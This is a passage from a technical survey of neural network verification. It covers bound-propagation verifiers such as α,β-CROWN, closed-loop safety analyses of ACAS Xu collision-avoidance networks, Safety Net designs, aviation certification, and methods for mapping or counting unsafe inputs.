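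*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used gradient ascent to raise the bound by adjusting all the slopes in small steps, a method that became known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early may leave the bound looser but still sound.

### Why small regions are easier

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap, and the verifier has to split. Splitting works because bounds are tighter on smaller regions. The input to a ReLU in the first layer is a weighted sum of the network's inputs, and over a box the width of its range is

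Σ |wᵢ| × (width of input i).

If every side of the box is ten times shorter, this range is ten times narrower and less likely to include zero, where the ReLU switches state. In the example, ReLU(x − 0.5) switches only at x = 0.5. An interval of width 0.1 placed at random between 0 and 1 has an 11% chance of containing that point, and an interval of width 0.01 has a 1% chance. If no ReLU switches inside the region, the margin is linear and its bound is exact.

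When a ReLU is still unstable, a smaller region reduces the error. The largest vertical gap in the triangle is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.25 when z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 but only 0.025 when z ranges from −0.05 to 0.05. Narrower ranges in one layer also lead to narrower ranges in the next. This explains why Reluplex verified small balls so much faster than large ones.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

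A verifier can make a problem smaller by halving the range of an input, as ReluVal does, or by splitting a ReLU, as Reluplex does.

Splitting inputs suits controllers with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. If all five contribute equally to a ReLU's range, halving one input's interval narrows that range by 10%. Halving all five intervals produces only 32 boxes and narrows the ranges throughout the network.

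For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel narrows the ReLU's range by only about 0.06%, and halving every pixel's range gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. ReluVal still had some success on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. It proved 956 of 1,000 test images safe when each pixel could change by 1, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, and 721 when each could change by 2. For larger changes, the share proved safe fell quickly towards zero, and more runs timed out.

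The number of ReLU splits depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, not on the number of pixels. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, usually only a small proportion of ReLUs are unstable for a given region. Neurify therefore splits unstable ReLUs, starting with those that influence the output most, and uses a linear solver to check each case. Because of the relaxation, the solver may return a false counterexample. Neurify runs the network on each counterexample and splits again if it is false. On average, Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal and 5,000 times faster than Reluplex.

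Current tools still follow this division. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large networks, while CORA splits both at once. nnenum and NNV still use star sets.

### Making each ReLU split count

Splitting a ReLU adds a condition that simple bound propagation can't use. In the example, if the verifier splits ReLU(x − 0.5), the margin is exactly 0.1 when the ReLU is active and 0.6 − x when it is inactive, which requires x ≤ 0.5. Plain CROWN ignores that condition and minimizes 0.6 − x over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which gives −0.4.

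Xu and colleagues found that using linear bounds alone makes the search incomplete. Some combinations of ReLU states are impossible for any input in the region, and the bounds can't always rule them out, even after the verifier has split every unstable ReLU. They therefore used a linear solver for a final check, but only where necessary, because solvers are slow and hard to run on a GPU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the condition into the bound itself. In the inactive case, x − 0.5 is never positive, so adding β(x − 0.5) for any β from 0 upwards can't raise the expression above the true margin:

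m ≥ 0.6 − x + β(x − 0.5).

The verifier can now take the minimum over the whole interval again. With β = 0 the bound is −0.4, and with β = 1 it is 0.1, which completes the proof. In a real network, each split ReLU has its own β, and gradient ascent adjusts the β values together with the slopes α. If a case is impossible, the bound can rise without limit, so the verifier can discard it. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete.

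They tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, checking one wrong label for each, with a limit of one hour:

| Verifier | Average seconds | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound with a linear solver | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| *Beta-CROWN* | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

*Beta-CROWN* examined about 200 times as many subproblems as the solver-based method in one-twentieth of the time. The figures for the other tools come from their own developers, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap.

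Another test shows how much branch and bound adds to fast bounds. Wang and colleagues used an MNIST network trained to resist attacks and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. CROWN alone proved 1% of 200 images robust, while *Beta-CROWN* proved 70.5%. No verifier could have proved more than 76.5%, because the network misclassified some images and an attack had found counterexamples for others.

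### How α,β-CROWN combines these ideas

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods in one program. On the image benchmarks that Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, it works in stages:

1. It searches for a counterexample with an adversarial attack, which can settle unsafe problems quickly.
2. If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds for the whole region. This settles many easy safe problems.
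3. If the bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound. On these networks it splits ReLUs and uses β to include the new conditions.

For problems with few inputs, it splits the input box instead. Much of its speed comes from the GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the program can bound thousands of cases together as large matrix multiplications because it no longer has to solve a separate linear problem for each one. With input splitting, it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

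Later versions also use *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of ReLU states. The BICCOS method derives them from cases that branch and bound has already settled. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust on the same MNIST network from 71% to 76%, close to the 76.5% limit.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

One weakness of α,β-CROWN was that it usually computed the ranges of the hidden ReLUs once, for the whole region, and kept using them after ReLU splits because recomputing them for every case would have taken too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) tightens these ranges with little computation by using conditions already available in the verifier. It also removes parts of an input box that earlier bounds have proved safe.

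In the running example, CROWN with a slope of 0 gives the bound 0.6 − x. This is positive only for inputs below 0.6, so it proves only those inputs safe. Clipping removes them and leaves the interval from 0.6 to 1. Both ReLUs are active there, so the next bound is exactly 0.1 and no split is necessary.

The method has two versions. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box, while *complete clipping* also uses the conditions to tighten the ranges of individual ReLUs. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, they compared with the existing verifier as follows:

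| Method | Subproblems | Total seconds | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| Relaxed clipping, after each split | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |

Complete clipping leaves the fewest subproblems but spends more time on each, so relaxed clipping is slightly faster here. On harder problems, complete clipping can save time overall. For one controller of a simulated drone, it finished in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and α,β-CROWN without clipping both reached the three-day limit. Clipping also helps with ReLU splits on images. On a benchmark with 100 image classes, it increased the number of proofs from 121 to 131 when combined with BICCOS.

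Davis and colleagues improved the choice of which ReLU to split. Their method tries out several candidates, looks two splits ahead, and favours a ReLU that makes both resulting cases easier. In one version, a split that fixes the states of a other ReLUs in one case and b in the other scores

ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. The trial splits take time, so the method uses them only near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects every later case.

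In α,β-CROWN, this made proofs 15% to 24% faster on average when they needed branch and bound, and it let the verifier solve two more problems. The gains were larger in Marabou, which solved 47 problems instead of 30 on one benchmark. But the extra work can slow down easy problems. One took Marabou 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard problem took 66 seconds instead of 538.

Other recent work lets verifiers handle larger and more varied networks. GenBaB, published in 2025 and now part of α,β-CROWN, applies branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques for spreading large networks over several GPUs. AI coding tools have also made verifiers easier to build. Ladner and colleagues describe vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.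 It combines star sets, linear relaxations with adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU.

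## 2019 to 2026: from single advisories to whole flights

Faster verifiers could check more properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but each property still described a single run of one network. In flight, the system runs once a second, and each advisory affects where the aircraft will be at the next run. *Closed-loop safety* means that this cycle never leads to a collision. Studies usually count a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a collision.

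### Why correct advisories can still end in a collision

Property 3, one of the ten open-loop properties from 2017, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and straight ahead. The property applies to each advisory separately, so a network could satisfy it while alternating between strong left and strong right every second. The drone would then weave along an almost straight line towards the intruder.

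A network can also give some wrong advisories and still avoid a collision, because a later advisory can often correct an earlier one in time. In the study of small-drone networks by Irfan and colleagues, all 45 networks that they checked box by box had counterexamples. When they added the motion of the aircraft, they could still prove that no collision would occur at one fixed pair of speeds.

### Where each advisory is safe

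One way to connect single network runs to whole flights is to derive the property to be verified from the aircraft's motion. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* for VerticalCAS, a simplified system they had built. VerticalCAS is loosely based on ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, and its advisories concern climbing and descending instead of turning. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

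Suppose the ownship is climbing at speed v, and an advisory tells it to accelerate at rate a until it climbs at speed w. After t seconds its gain in altitude is

vt + ½at² while it is still accelerating, and

wt − (w − v)²/(2a) once it has reached w.

For example, an ownship in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. It accelerates at a quarter of gravity, reaches that speed after about three seconds, and is 211 feet higher after ten. If a level-flying intruder will come within 500 feet horizontally in ten seconds, the climb is safe as long as the intruder is now less than 111 feet above the ownship, because the ownship will then pass more than 100 feet over it.

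This calculation assumes that the ownship follows one advisory throughout the encounter, which is stricter than necessary because the system can change its advice. Julian and colleagues therefore call an advisory *safeable* if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid a collision by then making the strongest available climb or descent. If every run of the network picks a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region will not cause a collision at any point in the flight, because each advisory still leaves a safe option a second later.

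The edges of these regions are curved, but Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced the curves with straight segments that slightly enlarged the unsafe region, and cut the result into thin slices. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them, about 9%. In two-thirds of these cases, the network advised "clear of conflict" when another advisory would have been safeable.

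Some of these were errors in which the network gave "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Others came from a requirement that no trained network could realistically meet. In some encounters, the region where climbing is unsafe and the region where descending is unsafe meet at a single point, and the network would have to switch between the two advisories exactly there. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which gives the network some room to switch.

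### Following every possible flight forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, took a more direct approach and calculated everywhere that an encounter could lead:

1. They divided the possible states of an encounter into small cells.
2. For each cell, they used ReluVal to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere inside it.
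3. They marked the cells in which an encounter can begin, at the edge of the sensors' range.
4. For each marked cell and each possible advisory, they calculated where the aircraft could be one second later, and marked every cell that overlapped this area.
5. They repeated step 4, adding new arrivals at the edge each time, until the marked cells included a collision or stopped changing.

If the marked cells stop changing and include no collision, the system is safe for any length of flight. The method treats every advisory found in a cell as possible throughout that cell, so it also follows some flights that could never happen. A proof of safety is therefore sound, but a marked collision may be a false alarm.

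The method required a lot of computation even for HorizontalCAS, a simplified system similar to ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs, and the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion ReluVal queries, which took 227 hours of processor time. They proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart.

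That proof assumed exact turn rates and an intruder that never turns, and it failed once the turn rates could vary slightly. The researchers then trained new networks with a lower penalty for issuing alerts. These networks were provably safe even when turn rates were off by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

The method could also account for slow pilots and inaccurate sensors. With a three-second delay, a pilot might keep climbing after the vertical system had switched its advice to descend. The ownship would then pass above the intruder's altitude, the system would reverse its advice, and the cycle could repeat until a collision. With a rule against a second reversal, the method could again prove the system safe. It could not prove the horizontal system safe with position errors of up to 5% of the distance. In many cells that system might advise either strong left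 or strong right, so it could keep alternating between them, much like the weaving network that satisfies property 3.

Irfan and colleagues used the same method for their small-drone networks. A first attempt with 6.86 million cells was inconclusive, but 34.6 million cells were enough to prove a separation of 1,000 feet. For the original lookup table, the same analysis could guarantee only 781 feet.

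### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to verify all 45 original ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds. They made the problem manageable by rounding the state of the encounter and searching backwards in time.

A modified version of the system rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to the centre of a cell before each run of a network. All states in a cell then receive the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once. This method needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size or type. However, the analysis applies to the system with the rounding step, not to the original.

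They also made several favourable assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. It flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
- The sensors are perfect.
- A collision counts only if it exists at one of the one-second steps.

Real flights are less orderly than the analysis assumes, but Bak and Tran argue that a collision-avoidance system should at least be safe under ideal conditions. A counterexample found under these assumptions is therefore stronger evidence against the system, while a proof of safety is weaker because it covers only ideal conditions.

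The search begins with every possible collision. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups. Each group also specifies the last advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude or converging vertically. For each group, the program works as follows:

1. It calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory. At a fixed turn rate, one second of flight multiplies the positions and velocities by a matrix, so the program can reverse it exactly.
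2. The advisory before that determines which network was in use. For each of the five possibilities, the program runs the corresponding network on every rounded state in the earlier set.
3. It keeps only the states in which the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1.
4. If one of these states lies beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an encounter can begin there and end in the collision. If not, the program goes back another second.
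5. If no states are left, no flight leads to this group of collisions.

The soundness proof is by contradiction. Suppose the program clears every group, but the rounded system has a flight that ends in a collision. The groups cover all collisions, so the last state of the flight belongs to one of them. The state one second earlier must be in the set from step 1, and step 3 keeps it because the network gave that advisory there. The same is true of every earlier state. The program would therefore have traced the flight back to its beginning and reported it, which contradicts the assumption.

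When the program finds such a flight, it tries the same starting state in the original system without rounding. If there is no collision, it halves one of the cell sizes and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original. In the main case, every starting state in a small ball leads to a collision through the same advisories. Because the motion is reversible, the ball ends up as a set of collision states with some volume, and small enough groups must fit inside that set. For the remaining cases, the proof relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, which Bak and Tran admit is less practical.

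They call this property completeness, but it is weaker than completeness for an ordinary verifier, because a proof for the rounded system does not establish whether the original is safe.

### Four collisions

The search for a full safety proof soon failed. Usually within a minute, it found a collision that also occurred in the original, unrounded system. Bak and Tran describe four collisions in detail, two of them from later searches with restricted speeds. Speeds are in feet per second:

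| Ownship | Intruder | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turns the ownship back into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft are converging vertically, and the system keeps advising right turns until they collide |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

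Bak and Tran found the second case especially concerning. At the start, the intruder is more than 61,000 feet away, and the ownship is already moving clear of its path. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. The system gives "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds and then advises right turns for almost a minute, which brings the aircraft within 254 feet of each other. Engineers often judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces total collisions in simulation, but a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

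Preventing the first collision may require a longer sensing range and networks retrained to use it. The third case is less severe, since the aircraft end up 498.5 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit. In the fourth, the switch occurs as the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship. The intruder has barely moved, but the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

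Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With smaller cells, they proved the rounded system safe in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million groups and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and further refinement revealed the third collision in the table.

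The proof has limited practical value. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. At such speeds, aircraft could also pass through the collision zone between the one-second checks. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole 1,000-foot zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say their analysis could be extended to continuous time, but they did not do this.

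They also repeated the HorizontalCAS test on the original, larger networks, with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The rounded system passed in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the forward method. But Julian and Kochenderfer's result is stronger because it applies to networks without rounding.

### How much do random simulations find?

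To compare their search with testing, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch averaged 17.07 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft converged vertically, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. Collisions are rarer in the second case because the aircraft have to meet horizontally at the moment they reach the same altitude.

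The simulations were also misleading about which speeds were dangerous. At equal altitude, no simulated collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second or an intruder slower than 928. The backward search found collisions involving an ownship at 882 and an intruder at 390.

Collisions become much more common when the intruder turns. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, ran a million simulations for each of several types of encounter at equal altitude. When all the starting conditions varied, about 8 encounters in a million ended in a collision if the intruder flew straight, and 411 to 599 did if it held a constant turn. (Their table labels the rates both as percentages and as collisions per million, but only percentages make sense because many of the figures are fractions smaller than one.) If a faster intruder chases the ownship, no controller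 can guarantee safety. Sheikhi and Bak thought verifying the original system over its full range of speeds and headings was beyond the tools of 2023, even for intruders that fly straight.

### Proving a safe rule first

Julian and colleagues had derived a safe rule from the motion of the aircraft and then checked the networks against it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A typical statement has the form

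start → [(controller; motion)*] safe.

The formula means that if the start conditions hold, the system is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the system then moves. The asterisk stands for "any number of rounds", so a proof covers operation of any length. Many other closed-loop tools cover only a fixed number of seconds.

Teuber and colleagues use the example of a car that approaches another car from behind. Suppose it is closing the gap at speed v and can brake at rate B. It needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing, so its controller should always keep

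gap > v²/(2B).

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, this distance is 10 metres. If the controller acts once a second, holding the current speed uses up another 10 metres, so it may hold speed only when the gap is more than 20 metres. A controller that obeys such a rule preserves the inequality in every round, so the cars never collide. Engineers can prove the rule safe once, without a neural network. Because the rule may permit many actions, they can then train a network to choose among them for comfort or fuel economy.

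The verifier then only has to check whether there is a state in which the inequality holds but the network's action breaks the rule. Teuber and colleagues proved that if the result is unsat, meaning no such state exists, the car controlled by the network is safe for unlimited time. An open-loop query is therefore enough for a closed-loop proof, provided that someone has already proved the rule.

Most verifiers can't handle the v² in this query. Teuber and colleagues wrote N³V, a program that encloses curved constraints between straight lines and passes the resulting linear problems to nnenum, a star-set verifier. Some of the counterexamples may be false because the lines only approximate the curves. But each one lies in a region of the input space where the network is linear, so N³V can easily check the exact curved constraint there.

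They tested the method on VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs, using a rule for safe advisories that earlier researchers had already proved. For intruders in level flight, the results depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – |
| Any of the six advisories to climb or descend | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

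In one counterexample, the system switches the ownship's advisory from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at that rate, and the aircraft collide six seconds later. Without the exact check, false counterexamples would have prevented the proof for "do not climb".

The two safe results have important limits. Like the earlier work on the rule, the analysis ignores every "clear of conflict" advisory, which accounted for two-thirds of the failures Julian and colleagues found in their own VerticalCAS networks. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search also found counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

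### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

All these methods can show that a network is unsafe, but someone then has to repair it. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) introduced a design for ACAS Xu that avoids this problem, called a *Safety Net*, which combines the network with part of the lookup table it was meant to replace. The values in the table divide the input space into boxes, and a verifier determines which advisories the network can give in each box. The system keeps the table's entries only for boxes where those advisories disagree with the table or the verifier can't decide. In operation, a small program first looks for the current state in the stored boxes and runs the network only if it isn't there.

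With this design, an inconclusive check increases memory use but does not affect correctness. The first version had 304,000 boxes and covered only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. The researchers ran a fast approximate verifier on every box and used Reluplex and another exact solver on those it left undecided.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) presented the first open-source version for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. It uses single grid points instead of boxes. The program runs the network at every point in the table and stores the points where the network and table disagree, so it needs no verifier. In operation, the system rounds each state to the nearest grid point, as in Bak and Tran's rounded system. Its output always matches the table at the grid points, but the study does not prove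 anything about the network's behavior between them.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored table entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory. Computing an advisory takes less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one per second.

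Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table for the real ACAS X would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS. But the tables for the two simplified systems are much smaller. Julian and Kochenderfer gave their sizes as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, with a score for every advisory at every grid point. The new Safety Nets return only the best advisory, which a plain list could store in one byte per grid point. The list would take about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, which has 2.15 million grid points, and about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, which has 36.5 million. Each list would be smaller than the Safety Net for the same system.

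Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB. Storing two advisories per byte would shrink the plain list to about 17 MiB. The study therefore shows how to make a network-based system match a table exactly, but not that the network saves memory. Networks might do better on the real tables, which are far larger, though Christensen and colleagues warn that their figures are a poor guide to the size of a production system.

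They also suggest giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself. This would remove the jump from −180 to 180 degrees that Bak and Tran suspected of causing a collision.

Matching the table doesn't make a system safe unless the table is safe. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier work found the original proposal for ACAS X unsafe. In the small-drone study, when turn rates varied by 0.1 degrees per second, Irfan and colleagues could guarantee 819 feet of separation with the networks but only 410 feet with the table, which is below the 500-foot limit. The analysis overestimates where the aircraft can go, so the 410-foot result doesn't prove that the table allows collisions. But a Safety Net could replace a network that has been proven safe with a table that hasn't.

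### Certification

Exact agreement with a table is nevertheless attractive for certification, because regulators can treat the table as the specification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers of machine-learning systems to put a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A Safety Net that rounds its inputs evaluates only grid points, all of which the developers have already checked. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check meets the agency's requirement and others on testing a model against its specification. The agency is still revising its guidance and released a new version for consultation in June 2026.

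The aviation industry is also writing its own standard for machine learning. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) has worked on it since 2019. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based a certification argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu controller on the committee's unfinished work.

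The document's number and title have since changed, and its planned publication date has slipped. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it under its earlier number, AS6983, as a process standard for products that use AI. By August 2025 it had become ARP6983 in the SAE series ("ARP" denotes a recommended practice) and ED-324 in the European series, and its title referred to machine learning instead of AI. That month, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft.

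In mid-2025, EUROCAE aimed to publish ED-324 by the end of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation, gave a new target of June 2026. A later version of EUROCAE's committee page, which lists the next meeting for 7 December 2026, still lists ED-324 as a draft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report from June, describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as collision avoidance.

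## 2020 to 2026: mapping all the safe inputs of a network

When a verifier finds a counterexample, it reports the region as unsafe (sat), whether the network fails in one tiny spot or across half the region. From 2020, researchers developed methods to find which inputs in a region are safe and what share of the region they fill. With such a map, engineers can compare two unsafe networks, choose where to retrain a network, or switch to a fallback system wherever it fails.

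### Exact preimages

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into that set. For example, the preimage of "strong left has the best score" contains every encounter in which the network advises strong left. Ordinary verification only checks whether a given region contains any points in the preimage of the wrong outputs. Someone who has the whole preimage can check any number of regions without running a verifier again.

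In 2020, Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, constructed exact preimages for networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. For a ReLU network, the preimage of a polytope is a finite collection of polytopes, which one can find by working backwards through the layers. The linear part of a layer is easy to reverse. If its outputs z = Wx + b must satisfy Az ≤ c, its inputs must satisfy

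AWx ≤ c − Ab,

which is again a single polytope. The ReLUs are what break the preimage into pieces. Suppose a layer has two ReLUs with inputs p and q, and their outputs must add up to at most 1. There are four cases:

- Both are active: p and q are at least 0, and p + q ≤ 1.
- Only the first is active: p is between 0 and 1, and q is at most 0.
- Only the second is active: q is between 0 and 1, and p is at most 0.
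- Both are inactive: p and q are at most 0, with no further condition.

With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ pieces, although many combinations of states never occur when the network has few inputs. Each ReLU in the first layer switches state along a flat surface, and n such surfaces divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

parts, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. *PREMAP* (2024) describes test versions of the VerticalCAS networks with 21 ReLUs in one hidden layer. With the intruder's climb rate fixed, three inputs vary, so at most 1,562 of the 2.1 million combinations can occur. In an ACAS Xu network, the first layer alone can divide the five-dimensional input space into 2.4 million parts, and each of the five later layers can divide every part again.

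Exact preimages are slow to compute even for the small networks. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exact preimage of one VerticalCAS advisory had an average of 131 pieces and took an average of an hour and three-quarters to compute across the networks tested.

### Counting the unsafe inputs

The size of the unsafe set may be enough to compare two networks. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, defined the task of counting the inputs in a region that violate a property. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so counting means measuring the volume of the violating inputs, or counting those that a computer's number format can represent.

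Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard as verification, because a count of zero proves the property. Marzari and colleagues showed that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P is the counting version of NP, and solving one of its problems means finding how many solutions exist, not just whether one exists. The proof that verification is NP-hard translates each 3-SAT problem into a verification problem in which each solution corresponds to one unsafe input, so a fast method for counting unsafe inputs would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If each clause has two items instead of three, a fast method finds a solution whenever one exists, but nobody knows a fast method for counting them all.

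An exact counter splits the region in half, runs a verifier on each half, and keeps splitting until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It then adds up the volumes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) lists exact results for three ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The networks were unsafe on 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20% of the region. A yes-or-no verifier would report only that all three violate the property, although the third fails on about fifteen times as much of the region as the first. Each count took between four and a half and twelve and a half hours.

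### How ε-ProVe builds its map

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, wanted the locations of the safe inputs as well as their number. Listing them exactly is at least as hard as counting them. Even a count within a fixed factor of the right answer is out of reach for any fast method without randomness, unless P = NP. Their method, ε-ProVe, therefore uses random samples and accepts a small, controlled error:

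1. It adds a final layer to the network that computes a single number, such as a margin, which is negative exactly where the network violates the property.
2. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box, runs the network on each, and records the lowest and highest results.
3. If the lowest result is zero or more, it lists the box as safe. If the highest is below zero, it lists the box as unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, it splits the box in two and returns to step 2 for each part. It splits where one cut best separates the safe samples from the unsafe ones.
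5. After a set number of splits, 18 in the experiments, it gives up on any box that is still mixed and leaves it off the safe list.

The splitting rule has a large effect on the number of boxes and the running time. On one ACAS Xu network, the rule in step 4 produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Splitting on a randomly chosen variable produced at least 22,853 boxes and took more than four minutes.

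The procedure resembles ReluVal's, but ReluVal's bounds can be too wide, which may make it split a safe box unnecessarily. ε-ProVe may instead list a box as safe when it contains a violation, because the range of a sample can be too narrow but never too wide.

### What a thousand safe samples show

Suppose someone draws 1,000 random inputs from a region and all of them are safe. If a share u of the region is unsafe, one random input misses that part with probability 1 − u, and all 1,000 miss it with probability

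(1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰.

For u = 0.69%, this comes to 0.1%. If the true unsafe share were larger, a sample with no failures would occur less than once in a thousand attempts, so we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.69% of the region is unsafe. This limit falls to 0.20% with 3,500 samples and to 0.0007% with a million.

This is weaker than a proof because the limit never reaches zero, so a counterexample may still exist. The unsafe part can be wide even if its volume is small. In five dimensions, a box with 0.69% of a region's volume can be 37% as wide as the region in every variable. The result is also little assurance against someone who searches for failures deliberately, since random sampling often misses adversarial perturbations.

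ε-ProVe has to make this kind of statement about many boxes at once, so it needs more samples per box. Let R be the share of each box that must be safe, α the required confidence, and m the number of boxes. The number of samples must be at least

log(1 − α^(1/m)) / log R.

For R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 10,000 boxes, this is about 3,200, so 3,500 is enough.

The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with probability at least α. The first concerns safety: in each box r on the safe list, "at most (1−R)·|r| points are not safe", where |r| is the volume of the box. The second concerns coverage. The boxes together have at least

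((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

times the volume of the true safe set, where d is the number of inputs. Here ε is the shortest side a box may have, and k is the largest whole number for which one could divide the true safe set into boxes whose sides are all at least kε. With five inputs, k = 100 guarantees 90% coverage, but k = 10 guarantees only 33%.

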